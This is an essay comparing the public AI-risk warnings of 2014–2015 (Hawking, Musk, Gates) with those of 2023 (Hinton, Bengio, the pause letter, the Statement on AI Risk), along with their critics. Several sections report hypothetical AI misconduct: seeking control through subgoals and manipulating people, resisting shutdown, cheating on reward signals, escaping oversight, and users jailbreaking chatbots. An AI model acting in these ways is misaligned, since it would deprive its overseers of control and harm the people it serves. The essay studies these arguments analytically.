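# From celebrity warners to scientist warners: how the messengers of AI risk changed between 2014 and 2023, and what that altered

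## The warnings of 2014–2015 and of 2023

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do what people need intelligence to do. Some people who think about AI have worried for decades that it could end badly for humanity. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the worry its usual form in 1965: a machine cleverer than any person could design a still cleverer machine, which could do the same again, leaving human intelligence far behind. In these discussions, superintelligence means an AI system much more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, and an existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

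Most of the public heard little about AI risk until 2014. Between the spring of that year and the end of 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Tesla and SpaceX head Elon Musk, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates all said publicly that AI could become a danger to humanity. Critics answered that none of the three worked in AI. In 2023 similar warnings came from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had done much of the research behind modern AI. The messenger (the person or group the audience believes a warning comes from) had changed much more than the message. To judge whether the change of messenger made the same claims more credible, one needs to know who said what and when, and what else was happening at the time.

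### 2014 and 2015

The first of these warnings appeared in the British newspaper The Independent on 1 May 2014. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, used the release of *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about a superhuman machine, to argue that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone outside four small non-profit institutes was studying how to avoid that outcome. The newspaper listed the authors' positions below the article. Hawking directed research in applied mathematics and theoretical physics at Cambridge. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate, were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Stuart Russell was a computer science professor at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook.

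Only Hawking's name made the headline. Olle Häggström (2014), a Swedish mathematician, noted this on his blog and said that if he had to bet on which of the four had initiated and written the article, he would bet on Tegmark, who had published a very similar text before. This was a guess from style, but it is a reminder that the messenger of any of these warnings may not have written it.

Musk was next. On Twitter in August he recommended *Superintelligence*, a new book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced the tweet with the date 3 August; other reports give 2 August, probably because of time zones. On 24 October, at the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department, an audience member asked Musk about AI. He called it probably "our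 biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to support some national or international regulation, as Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported. He also said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Editors favoured that phrase, and three days later it was in the headline of Kedmey's (2014) *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*.

Hawking gave his best-known warning about AI in a BBC interview, which was broadcast on 2 December 2014 according to AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014). He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer system that Intel had just rebuilt with help from the keyboard company SwiftKey, whose software learned to suggest his next word. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* shows that the interviewer had asked about this equipment. Hawking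 replied that primitive AI had been very useful to him, but that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

Gates added his own warning on 28 January 2015, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). A user asked how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be, and whether encrypting all internet traffic could protect people from it. Gates did not answer the question about encryption. He said that he was "in the camp that is concerned", that the trouble would start a few decades after machines had taken over many jobs, and that he agreed with Musk.

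The remarks that made these three men the public face of AI risk were a book recommendation and a few answers to other people's questions. None of the three published his own analysis at the time, so people who believed them were mostly relying on who the men were.

The last of the 2014–2015 warnings, unlike the earlier ones, was an open letter. It followed a private conference of AI researchers, lawyers and economists, held in early January 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for the conference, according to CRASSH, another Cambridge research centre. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced the letter on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatures that day, nearly all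 from AI scientists and AI safety researchers. When AI Magazine reprinted the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its editor put the number at nearly 7,000.

The letter was milder than the other statements. Its signers asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and on avoiding "potential pitfalls". It does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", although the accompanying list of research topics includes the possible loss of control over superintelligent systems. Musk gave $10 million for this kind of research.

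### 2023

Eight years later the Future of Life Institute wrote another letter, which it dates to 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it). The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its 31,810 signatories included Bengio, Russell, Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Gates declined to sign, arguing that a pause by one group would not solve the problem. Hinton, who still worked for Google, did not sign either.

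Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023. He was 75, a professor emeritus at Toronto and a vice president at the company. According to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he gave his age as part of the reason. The other reason was that he no longer believed, as he long had, that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. He changed his mind partly because many copies of one model can share at once whatever any of them learns. He told The New York Times that AI might eventually threaten humanity, and repeated the warning at a conference two days later, saying "I'm sounding the alarm". He offered no solution. He thought that stopping development might be rational but would not happen, and he did not accuse Google of wrongdoing.

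On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published the Statement on AI Risk. The one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree on it than on a long letter. Hinton and Bengio signed, along with more than a hundred professors of AI. The heads of three companies then building the most capable systems also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Gates, who had not signed the March letter calling for a pause in AI training.

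### What makes a messenger credible

Psychologists use the term "source credibility" for how much an audience believes a messenger. They usually divide it into expertise (whether the messenger knows the subject) and trustworthiness (whether the messenger will be honest about it).

Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss published the classic experiment on source credibility in 1951. They gave college students identical articles on contested questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, and varied only the name attached. Some students were told that the submarine article came from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, and others that it came from Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. Both groups learned the facts about equally well, but immediately after reading, more students moved towards the article's view when they thought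 the source was trustworthy. Four weeks later that advantage had gone. In a 1953 book, Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley distinguished a source's expertise from its trustworthiness.

Lim and Schmälzle (2023), in *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages*, summarize the literature as showing that what people think of a source affects how they judge its message. The effect was slight in their own experiment. They showed 142 young adults thirty short messages against vaping, half from a language model and half from real tweets, and told only some participants which were which. Without labels, the language model's messages scored 4.31 out of 5 for effectiveness and the tweets 4.18. With labels, the scores were 4.23 and 4.21. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount, but neither the fall in the language model's score nor the rise in the tweets'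 score was significant on its own.

Neither experiment closely matches the case of AI warnings. Lim and Schmälzle compared a machine with people. Hovland and Weiss compared a revered scientist with an enemy newspaper, Pravda, but English-speaking audiences trusted Hawking far more than Pravda. He was perhaps the most famous living scientist, and people who treat scientific genius as one general quality might have thought him at least as expert as Hinton, whom they had never heard of.

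The distinction between expertise and trustworthiness separates the two standard objections to AI warnings. The outsider objection, that a warning deserves little weight because the person giving it does not work in AI, concerns expertise. The interest objection, that a warning deserves little weight because the person or company giving it gains from it, concerns trustworthiness. A messenger can be vulnerable to one objection but not the other.

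### Who knew, and who stood to gain

Hawking had no research record in AI. He also had very little to gain from warning about it, because he was already world-famous and sold nothing that depended on AI. His one relevant connection was to the institutes that wanted more research on the subject. He sat on the CSER advisory board with Tegmark and Russell, as the University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned when the Independent article appeared.

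Musk was not an AI researcher either, but he had money in the field. He, the actor Ashton Kutcher and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had together put $40 million into Vicarious, a company trying to build a machine that thinks like a person. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he had not invested for the return and wanted to "keep an eye on" AI (quoted in Manchester University's *Worries Musk*). One can read the investment as a conflict of interest or as a source of inside knowledge. His position was more awkward in 2023. He had helped to found OpenAI in December 2015 and later fallen out with it. In the month of the pause letter he registered his own AI company, which a six-month halt on the most advanced systems would have helped to catch up.

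Gates was closer to being an expert than the other two, having spent his career in software, though not in AI research. Microsoft had AI products to sell, so his warning went, if anything, against the company's interest. In the same Reddit session, he talked about advances in personal computing that use AI, as Quartz reported in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*.

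Hinton and Bengio have far more expertise in AI than the celebrities who gave the earlier warnings. People often introduce them as the two computer scientists whose work other researchers cite most. Citation counts are a good measure of how much colleagues have built on a person's work, but they don't measure skill at forecasting. Hinton and Bengio also shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun of Facebook for their work on neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units.

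Hinton's resignation made it harder to accuse him of self-interest, since he gave up a senior post before he spoke. The sacrifice was smaller at 75 than it would have been at 45, and it brought him a great deal of attention. But he was also warning that his life's work might turn out to be a catastrophe, which is an odd thing to say for personal gain. Bengio stayed in his job running an academic institute in Montreal. A pause would have affected the kind of research that made his name, but more public money for AI safety could have benefited academics like him. The company heads had as good a claim as anyone to know what their systems could do, but they also had the most to gain from how governments reacted.

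### The neat picture and the signature lists

People understandably tend to remember this history as celebrities warning first and scientists later. Michael Shermer's 2017 *Scientific American* column, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, opens by quoting Musk, Hawking and Gates in turn and does not mention Russell.

Yet Russell, as much of an AI insider as anyone, was there from the first article and went on warning through 2023. The signature list at the foot of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) fits even less well with a simple shift from celebrities to scientists. It includes Hawking and Musk, but also Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Hassabis, the president of the main AI society and the research director of Google, though it does not show when each of them signed. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone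 Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that press coverage of the letter kept going back to the same "non-AI researchers". The 2014–2015 warnings were therefore celebrity warnings at least partly because of the names chosen for headlines.

Hinton and Bengio's willingness to warn of extinction was new in 2023. In 2015 they had signed a call for research that almost anyone in the field could accept. LeCun, the third prize-winner, signed it too, but he signed neither of the 2023 texts.

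Celebrities were still involved in 2023. Hawking had died in 2018, but Musk's signature was among the first things newspapers mentioned about the pause letter, and the signers of the Statement on AI Risk include the singer Grimes. Tegmark was a co-author of the 2014 article, the contact for the 2015 letter and president of the institute behind the pause letter. To a fair extent, the same small group was behind the warnings throughout, though the most prominent names changed.

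### What else changed between the two dates

If people took the 2023 warnings more seriously, the involvement of Hinton and Bengio is one possible explanation. The most obvious alternative is the technology itself. To show how fast AI was moving in 2014, Hawking, Russell and colleagues had to point to Siri, self-driving cars and a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which anyone could talk to, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. By May, readers could form an opinion about machine intelligence by using it themselves, without relying on experts.

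The effect of the technology itself is hard to separate from that of the change in messenger, because Hinton spoke up after systems like GPT-4 had changed his mind. The public may have been persuaded by the technology directly, by Hinton, or by both.

There was also far more news about AI in 2023. People encountered the warnings more often and from more sources, while they were already reading about chatbots in schools and offices. Repetition can make a claim feel more plausible, whoever makes it.

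The company heads' signatures could have strengthened or weakened the warning. It is striking when a manufacturer says that his own product might kill everyone, but he is also easy to accuse of self-interest, and his signature appeared alongside Hinton's.

The signers also asked for different things. In 2015 they wanted research money, while in March 2023 they wanted a halt, which gave companies and governments something to refuse. A demand for a halt gets a reaction that a request for funding does not, even when the same people sign both.

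Finally, the same messenger's influence can change over time. In 2014, Pasick introduced Musk as a man people sometimes compared to the comic-book hero Tony Stark. By the spring of 2023, Musk owned Twitter and was a divisive figure in American politics, so his name on the pause letter probably put off some readers who had been impressed by his tweet about Bostrom's book.

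## What the warnings claimed

Comparing Hawking with Hinton isolates the effect of the messenger only if both men said the same thing. The warnings are hard to compare because their lengths differ so much. Hawking's answer to the BBC in December 2014 has four sentences on AI, and Gates's answer on Reddit has five. Bengio's essay of May 2023 has several thousand words, and the Statement on AI Risk, which he signed eight days later, has 22. A short text has room for a claim but not for many reasons, so some of the apparent difference between 2014 and 2023 comes from comparing brief remarks with an essay.

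### The 2014 article

Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek made the fullest case from 2014–2015 in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article of about 500 words in The Independent. They argue that no law of physics stops anyone from arranging particles to compute better than those in a human brain, so human intelligence is not an upper limit. They then use I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines to conclude that an "explosive transition is possible". Such machines might outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand.

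The authors also sort the risks by how far off they are. In the near term they worry about weapons that choose their own targets, and in the medium term about economic upheaval. They write that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on whether anyone can control it at all. To illustrate their complaint about the shortage of research, they say that if a superior alien civilization sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would not simply promise to leave the lights on.

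Most of these claims are modest. Smarter machines can be physically possible and still be far off or hard to build, and the warning claims only that self-improvement could happen. But it lists what a superintelligent machine would be able to do without explaining why the machine would do any of it to us. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out that summer, argues that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a capable system might seek resources and resist being switched off, whatever its makers had asked for. Without that step, readers have to supply the machine's motive themselves, probably from films.

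### Hawking, Musk and Gates on their own

Hawking gave the BBC a shorter version of his article. He said that full AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He gave no date, evidence or remedy. He also sounded surer than his article. He said that full AI "could" end the human race, but that it "would" take off and that people "would be superseded". In the longer quotation in *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), the take-off follows "once humans develop artificial intelligence", as if developing it were enough.

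Musk said more than Hawking, in more places, and his statements are not very consistent. In a second tweet of August 2014, which Pasick reproduced, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but called that outcome increasingly probable. (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do.) At MIT in October he was more tentative, and began his remark about the biggest existential threat with "If I had to guess". *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, includes the rest of the demon passage, in which Musk said that the man with the pentagram and the holy water in the stories is sure he can control the demon, and it never works out. Musk was raising the same question about control as the 2014 article, but he used a horror story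 instead of an argument.

Musk made his most specific claim in November 2014, in a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas. The comment soon disappeared from the site, but his spokespeople confirmed it. According to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, he put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. He cited progress at groups like DeepMind, the London company Google had bought that year, and said people without direct exposure to such groups had no idea how fast they were progressing. In the longer text in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a forum post about the deleted comment, he also said the leading companies saw the danger but believed they could stop bad superintelligences from escaping onto the internet.

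One of the celebrities offered evidence from inside the field, but readers could not check it. He also did not stick to his forecast. In January 2015 he told Reddit users that the time frame was "not immediate" and that AI safety needed a lot more work, according to TheBlaze (2015). The ten years he forecast ended in November 2024 without a superintelligence, but "something seriously dangerous" is so vague that the forecast is hard to judge.

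Gates thought that the first stage, in which machines take over many jobs, should be good if people managed it well. A later stage worried him, but he did not say what might go wrong in it and deferred to Musk. The Fiscal Times (2015) traced Musk's concern to Bostrom, a philosopher whose book set out the argument. A week before he gave his answer, Gates had told Backchannel, an online technology magazine, that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down", according to Engadget.

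### Hinton's change of mind

Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton told MIT Technology Review he had "suddenly switched" his views. He gave his reasons in the summary of a lecture at Cambridge on 25 May (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). Later that year he repeated them in nearly the same words, adding a point about control, in the abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023).

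A digital computer keeps software separate from hardware, so the same program runs identically on different machines. That separation takes a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. Low-power analog hardware instead computes with continuous physical quantities such as voltages, and each machine can learn to exploit its own quirks. Brains work more like this. But what one machine has learned is useless on any other, so its knowledge is lost when the hardware fails. A newer machine can learn it only by imitating the older one's outputs, much as a pupil learns from a teacher, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

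Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can each study different data and share what they learn without having to teach one another. They do this by averaging the changes to their weights, the numbers that set the strength of their connections. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Digital machines can also use backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. At large scale, it works much better than any method yet found for analog hardware. He concludes that large-scale digital computation is "probably far better" than biology at acquiring knowledge and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

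Hinton's argument resembles what Hawking told the BBC. Hawking said machines could redesign themselves faster than humans evolve, while Hinton says they can copy knowledge faster than humans can teach it. Hinton's version does not need a machine that redesigns itself, and engineers can check its main step because they already train large models this way. That step was not new in 2023. Bengio makes the same point in his essay, and one of the papers he cites for it dates from 2012, two years before Hawking's article. By 2023 models trained this way could do far more, and Hinton drew a conclusion from facts that he and his colleagues had known for years.

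The jump from knowledge to intelligence is bigger than Hinton makes it sound. He told the EmTech Digital conference that a system can know a thousand times as much as a person, but such a system can still reason worse. He also said that models were only "starting to do" commonsense reasoning. None of this shows that a more intelligent machine would be dangerous. His reason for thinking it would be, which Brown reported from the same talk, concerns subgoals, the intermediate aims that a system sets itself on the way to a goal. He said that someone would eventually let AI systems create their own subgoals, and that a system would quickly find that getting more control helps with almost everything else. It could get that control by manipulating people, having read every novel and all of Machiavelli.

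The later abstract also gives a reason for less concern, which is that digital minds should be less prone to religion and war because they did not evolve. But Hinton thinks people probably could not stop a superintelligence that wanted to take control, so he sees how to ensure that it never wants control as the most urgent research question in AI.

Hinton hedged more than the headlines suggested. He told the BBC that chatbots were not more intelligent than people "as far as I can tell", though he thought they soon might be (quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*). In *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, Daniel (2023) reports that Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic", partly because China would carry on if the United States stopped. He wanted development to continue, with "comparable resources" going into safety. On slowing down,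 Hinton's position in 2023 was closer to Gates's in 2015 than to Bengio's.

### Bengio's essay

Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, published on his own website on 22 May, is the most careful of these texts. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. His first hypothesis is that a machine can have human-level intelligence, because the brain is a biological machine. His second is that a computer that could learn as well as a person would overtake people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read the whole internet. A brain uses about 12 watts of power, while the kind of computing cluster that trains a leading language model uses about a million.

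From these he derives three claims. People could build a superintelligent system that pursues its own goals, because they already know how to train weaker goal-directed systems through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Such a system could go rogue unless its goals strictly included human well-being. People could therefore build a rogue AI as soon as they understood how to build superintelligence.

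Bengio admits that the claim about goals is "basically a consequence" of his definitions, and he concludes only that rogue AI could exist. The three claims also don't address whether a rogue system could overpower governments and companies, which might have very capable AI of their own by then.

Most of Bengio's essay is about how a rogue AI might arise. In the simplest case, instructions for building one are public and one genocidal person uses them. A rogue AI could also arise without anyone intending harm, if a military system built to destroy an enemy's computer network decides that people are in the way. A system might also learn to cheat on its own reward signal and then do anything to keep the reward coming, which Bengio compares to drug addiction and to corporations lobbying to change the laws meant to restrain them. Competition between companies and between armies could favour more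 autonomous systems even if nobody wanted one that escaped control.

Bengio's evidence from existing systems is modest and fairly specific. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to avoid bad behaviour, but within months users had found ways round the restrictions, a practice known as jailbreaking. Auto-GPT, a program that has a language model pursue a goal by prompting itself, showed that people could turn a chatbot into something more like an agent. Bengio says that dangerous AI systems of the kind he describes did not exist, and that language models had little or no agency. Jailbreaking is good evidence that companies could not reliably control their products, but weaker evidence about systems seeking control, because in each case a person was trying to get round the rules.

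As a start, he wanted national laws and international treaties to ban AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 that have autonomy and agency. He also wanted less poverty, better mental health care and an end to war, so that fewer people might want to build a rogue AI. He rejected the idea of a world government watching every citizen because he thought it would care mostly about keeping power.

The essay gives no date, saying only that superintelligence looked closer than most people had expected a year before. A month later, Bengio wrote in the abstract to *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that many experts thought superhuman abilities could arrive in a few years, though it could also take decades. He added that he would really like to be convinced that there was no need to worry.

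### The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk

The two open texts of 2023 had to suit many signatories, and neither has an argument as full as Bengio's. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), known as the pause letter, describes AI laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators can understand, predict or reliably control. It then asks whether we should let machines flood us with propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization. Only the last two questions are about the danger Hawking described, and the letter does not answer them.

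*Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter* (2023) called for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months that included all the key developers. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, watermarks on AI-generated content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause would not cover all AI research or products already on the market.

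Unlike the 2014–2015 remarks, the letter has footnotes. It cites OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by Microsoft researchers, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, to support its statement that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, so both sources came from companies that had reasons to make GPT-4 look impressive. The letter also cites twelve works on the wider risks, including the book that Musk had recommended on Twitter in 2014.

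The Statement on AI Risk is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI. It has no footnotes and gives no reason for the ranking, so someone who read that sentence alone could judge it only by who had signed it. The Center for AI Safety explained in an accompanying text that people still found it hard to speak up about the most extreme risks, and that the statement was meant to make this easier.

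### The claims side by side

| Warning | How the harm happens | Time scale | Evidence cited | Remedy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking and co-authors in The Independent, 2014 | Machines improve themselves and escape control | Decades, by implication | Siri, self-driving cars, *Jeopardy!* | More research | "Possible" |
| Hawking to the BBC, 2014 | Machines redesign themselves and supersede people | None | None | None | "Could" end the human race |
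| Musk, 2014–2015 | People lose control of superintelligence | Five to ten years, later "not immediate" | Progress at DeepMind | Regulation, safety research | "Probably" the biggest threat |
| Gates, 2015 | Not stated | Decades after machines take over many jobs | None | Careful management, no slowdown | "Concerned" |
| Hinton, 2023 | Systems that learn better than people seek control | Perhaps soon | What GPT-4 knows, how copies share learning | As much effort on safety as on development, no pause | "May", "probably" |
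| Bengio, 2023 | People build a rogue AI, deliberately or not | A few years or decades | Jailbreaks, Auto-GPT | Ban on powerful autonomous systems, treaties | Could happen, "a lot of uncertainty" |
| Pause letter, 2023 | A race produces systems nobody can control | None for loss of control | Reports on GPT-4, research literature | Six-month halt, regulators | "Can pose profound risks" |
| Statement on AI Risk, 2023 | Not stated | None | None | Global priority | Risk assumed, no probability |

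The warnings in both periods make the same central claim, that people may build machines more intelligent than themselves, that nobody knows how to be sure of controlling them, and that too few people are working on the problem. Bengio's hypothesis about the brain restates the physicists' point about particles in biological terms. Both periods also compare AI with nuclear weapons. Musk called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, while the Statement on AI Risk, more mildly, puts the two side by side.

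The warnings changed most in how they used existing systems as evidence. The 2014 article could cite only products that did one job well, and it asked readers to imagine the rest. Hinton and Bengio could cite GPT-4 and its failures. This evidence made it more plausible that superintelligence might come soon, but it gave much less support to the claim that people would lose control of it, because none of these texts describes a system that had tried to take control of anything.

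The explanation of how AI could become dangerous also changed. Hawking's warning centered on runaway self-improvement, which plays little part in Hinton's or Bengio's case. They put more weight on the goals of AI systems and on people who would misuse AI.

Time scales generally got shorter, although the shortest forecast in the table is Musk's earlier one of five years. Musk had already leaned towards regulation at MIT, but the demand for a halt was new. Hinton, the most famous messenger of 2023, thought a halt was hopeless.

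### Better reasons or more authority

Bengio's essay and Hinton's lecture gave better reasons for concern than Hawking, Musk or Gates had. Both explained why a capable system might seek control, which the 2014 article did not, and Bengio also answered objections. The best comparison for their work, however, is Bostrom's book, and they added less to that. The book already contained the argument that control is a useful subgoal, and Bengio credits much of his own analysis to the AI safety literature. The most distinctive addition was Hinton's point about copies sharing what they learn, which concerns how intelligent machines might become, not whether they would turn against people. Much of the reasoning came from philosophers and small institutes, and the two scientists gave it the standing it had lacked.

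The two scientists' warnings were not entirely independent. Bengio thanks Hinton for comments on a draft of his essay, along with Krueger, who had proposed the one-sentence statement. Colleagues normally read each other's drafts, but agreement between two people who have discussed an argument is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two who reached it separately.

Most people never read the long texts. They saw a headline, a clip or the Statement on AI Risk, and the reasons they saw were no better than in 2014. Unlike Hawking's four sentences to the BBC, the statement does not explain how AI could threaten humanity. For that audience, the main difference in 2023 was that the warnings carried more authority.

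Some people who already knew the arguments saw it that way too. When someone shared *How Rogue AIs may Arise* on LessWrong, a forum whose members had discussed AI risk for years, one commenter praised the essay as a possible introduction to the subject. The commenter liked its length and lack of jargon, but found it "uniquely useful" that it came from an AI person and not from an AI safety person.

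## How critics answered Hawking, Musk and Gates

Within a week of Gates's answer on Reddit, the journalist Erik Sofge replied to it in Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). He wrote that Musk and Gates brought money and influence to the cause and Hawking brought intellect, but that they had no sign that superintelligence was a real threat. He then printed answers from four people who built AI systems: LeCun, Bengio, and Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, the founders of Vicarious, a company Musk had invested in to keep a close eye on AI. Sofge said he had picked them for their research experience, not their opinions. If they treated superintelligence as a low priority, he asked, why should "random, unsupported comments", even from Gates, convince anyone otherwise?

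Sofge made two arguments. The first was that AI was nowhere near human intelligence and that programs did not improve themselves in the way the warnings described. Its strength depends on the evidence, whoever makes it. The second was the outsider objection, which depends on who is speaking.

Most of the replies between 2014 and 2017 mix remarks about the warners with remarks about the technology, sometimes in neighbouring sentences. In the summer of 2017 the website TechCrunch asked Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, about Musk's latest warning. Brooks said that Musk, Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees did not work in AI, and that people who did "know how hard it is to get anything to actually work", according to *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017).

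### How far AI had to go

Brooks (2015) had already made the argument about machines at more length in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. He called "intelligence" a suitcase word, AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for a word that people pack with many meanings. If a person can describe a photograph, we can safely assume that he understands a good deal about the things in it. We wrongly assume the same of a program, which can describe the photograph without a person's wider competence.

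*Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* reprints the main part of this argument, although its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the organisations most worried about superintelligence. Brooks granted that programs were labelling images far better in 2014 than AI practitioners would have predicted five years earlier, but he said nobody knew how long the next step would take. Getting from backpropagation to deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) had taken thirty years, and during that time many researchers were wrongly sure that backpropagation had no future. Brooks used this history to show that the timing of progress is hard to predict. It also shows that specialists underestimated a method in their own field, one that Hinton had spent those decades defending.

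Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had worked on the open letter of January 2015, gave a more mathematical reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. He told Popular Science that something can be possible in principle but stay out of reach, because some problems get exponentially harder. For example, if each extra variable in a planning problem doubles the number of plans a machine has to check, a thousand times the computing power would let it handle only about ten more variables. If designing a better AI is like this, a machine that redesigned itself would soon run into diminishing returns, and there would be no explosion.

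Selman said there might be fundamental barriers to machines that could do creative work such as mathematics or programming, but he did not claim to have shown that such barriers exist. He would not rule out a runaway system, and thought studying the question was a job for "a few people".

Other critics disputed the idea that an intelligent machine would have desires of its own. Ramez Naam, a novelist and former Microsoft manager, collected their remarks in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, said that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy" and that a computer can get much better at reaching goals without ever creating its own. LeCun drew the same distinction for Popular Science. Naam asked who would want a self-driving car that might one day not feel like driving its owner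 to work.

This is a good answer to films about robots that rebel, but a poor answer to Bostrom's book, in which the machine's makers supply the goal. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, made this complaint in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a few days after Naam's post. In fairness to Etzioni, the critics were answering the version in the news, because Hawking, Musk and Gates had not explained Bostrom's argument in their warnings.

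Andrew Ng, who had founded the deep-learning project Google Brain and was now chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, agreed that computers were getting more intelligent. But he said that most of the people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to "sentience and consciousness". Hawking, Musk and Gates, however, had not said that a dangerous machine would have to be conscious. Ng also thought robot truck drivers, which could put a great many people out of work, were a more serious subject than the Terminator, and that spring he compared worrying about evil AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

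The argument that superintelligence is a long way off works best against Musk's deleted forecast of something seriously dangerous within five or ten years, which deserved the critics' scorn. It works much less well against Gates, who expected the trouble a few decades after machines took over many jobs. Sofge noticed that his four researchers' answers all concerned time, but those answers do not contradict Gates's timeline, and Hawking had given the BBC no dates.

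### Hype and the Luddite Award

Some of the irritation came from AI's history of hype and had little to do with whether the warnings were true. Predictions of doom, like predictions of paradise, imply that powerful machines are nearly here. AI had already gone through several cycles in which excited promises led to disappointment and then to cuts in research budgets. In 2013 LeCun had written that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades", a line Alexander reproduced from a Slate article.

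Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was irritated too. In June 2015 he told The Wall Street Journal that stories about the Terminator had come to "dominate the entire landscape", a remark quoted in the blog post *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* (2015). He said people had gone from thinking it terrible that AI had failed to thinking it terrible that it had succeeded. Yet Suleyman had signed the open letter of January 2015, and according to Alexander, he and his co-founders had made an AI ethics board one of their conditions for joining Google. He seems to have objected more to the tone of the discussion than to the discussion itself.

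George (2016) is a similar case. As one of Sofge's four experts, he had helped to show that fear of superintelligence was far-fetched. A year later he wrote that "superintelligent AI has the capacity to solve" many of humanity's biggest problems, such as climate change and disease, and asked readers not to let media hype distract them from this potential. He also mentioned that his company, Vicarious, had contributed to the open letter. It is hard to believe that superintelligence is both too remote to worry about and near enough to get excited about, and Vicarious had investors who preferred the optimistic view.

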